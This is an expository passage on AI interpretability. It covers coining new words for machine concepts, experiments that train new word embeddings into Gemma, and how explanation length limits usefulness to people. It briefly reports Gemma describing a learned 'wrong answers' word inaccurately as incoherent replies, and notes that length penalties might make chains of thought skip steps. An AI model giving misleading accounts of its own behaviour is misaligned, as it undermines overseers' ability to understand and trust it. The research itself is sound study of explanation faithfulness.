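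Suppose a model sorts reviews mostly by sentiment but partly by how formal they are. An explanation that mentions only sentiment will pass the test because it helps readers predict the model's output on most reviews, but it will mislead them about the formal ones.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words. Researchers who find a pattern in a network that roughly tracks sentiment might call it "sentiment-M" (M for machine) to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. A good new word would be specific enough to be informative but general enough to come up often, and people could combine it with words they already know.

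The strongest support for the idea comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles. So people can learn some concepts that began in a machine. But these players were among the best alive, and the researchers had looked for concepts that people could learn. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can use a word to refer to a concept before they understand it, and that a new word is useful only if a learner can come to understand it.

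One objection to the proposal is that models will come to share our concepts as they improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that a machine that outperforms people must be doing something people don't yet know how to do, so the gap between its concepts and ours should eventually widen. A second objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express anything a new word can. They agree that such descriptions may be possible, but say they would be too cumbersome to use. New words also make further words possible, as "house" did for "houseboat".

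Later experiments by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues partly tested the second objection. To add a word to Gemma, they changed only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. Using 2,100 examples for each concept, they adjusted those numbers until prompts containing the word produced the right kind of answer, such as flattery.

Next, they asked Gemma to describe what the new word meant. Gemma had never seen a definition. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured how far the answers moved towards the training examples:

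share of gap closed = (score with the description − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

They scored the word and its synonyms in the same way. By this measure, "lack" closed (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65%, of the gap in sentence count in the informal experiment. These are some of the results from the main one:

| Concept | New word | Gemma's description of it | Best one-word synonym |
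|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, descriptions in ordinary English did almost as well as the new words. That favours the objection, but people chose these concepts and already have names for them. For the habit of using "like" frequently, the new word conveyed the habit fully, but Gemma's description of it kept only about a third of the effect.

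A description can also produce the intended behaviour in the model while misinforming people. Gemma said the word for wrong answers meant truncated, incoherent replies, "like a digital shrug". Someone who read that would expect half-finished sentences, not incorrect answers. Yet Gemma's long description of this word scored 127% in the table, so the answers it produced were wrong more consistently than those in the training examples.

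One experiment came closer to a concept specific to machines. The researchers trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. People have no everyday name for that quality. The new word could elicit it from Gemma, which a few examples in the prompt generally failed to do.

These experiments taught words to a model, but for a word to serve as an explanation, people have to learn it. The simulation test can show whether learning it is worth the effort. One group of listeners could study labelled examples of the new word, while another read the best available description in ordinary English. If the first group then predicted the model's behaviour better, the word would have conveyed something the description couldn't.

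### Explanations too long to use

Without new words, an explainer can add detail until the description is accurate, but the amount of detail needed grows quickly. Suppose a model decides on loans using ten yes/no facts about each applicant. If each fact counts for or against approval independently, ten sentences can describe the model. If the effect of each fact can depend on each of the others, there are also 45 pairs to describe. A full list of decisions, one for every combination of facts, has 2^10 = 1,024 entries. A request to a chatbot has far more than ten features that might matter.

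A model listener can read 1,024 entries almost instantly and use them all, whereas a person would give up. So a score from a model listener can keep rising as the explanation gets longer, long after the explanation has stopped being useful to people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim make a similar point about mapping every circuit in a network. Biologists have mapped the complete wiring of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but that wasn't enough to understand the worm.

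Training can make a model's chain of thought longer or shorter. Reinforcement learning lengthened the chains of thought in Hase and Potts' experiments, while Korbak and colleagues warn that a penalty on length could make a model skip important steps. Extra text isn't always informative. When Hase and Potts raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort without further training, listeners became no better at detecting the influence of cues.

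Researchers could partly address this by reporting scores at several fixed lengths, such as 50, 200 and 1,000 words. A developer could then choose the shortest explanation that is accurate enough for the purpose, and see how much accuracy a shorter one loses. For human readers, reading time is a better measure than word count.

Another option is to keep the first explanation short and let the reader ask for more. Africa counts the ability to ask follow-up questions or pose hypothetical cases among the main attractions of explanations in words. Such questions also make the model's task easier, since the models trained on real conversations were much better at judging a named change than at explaining their behaviour from scratch. But the reader has to think of the right question, and a loan applicant who doesn't suspect that her postcode counted against her won't ask about it.
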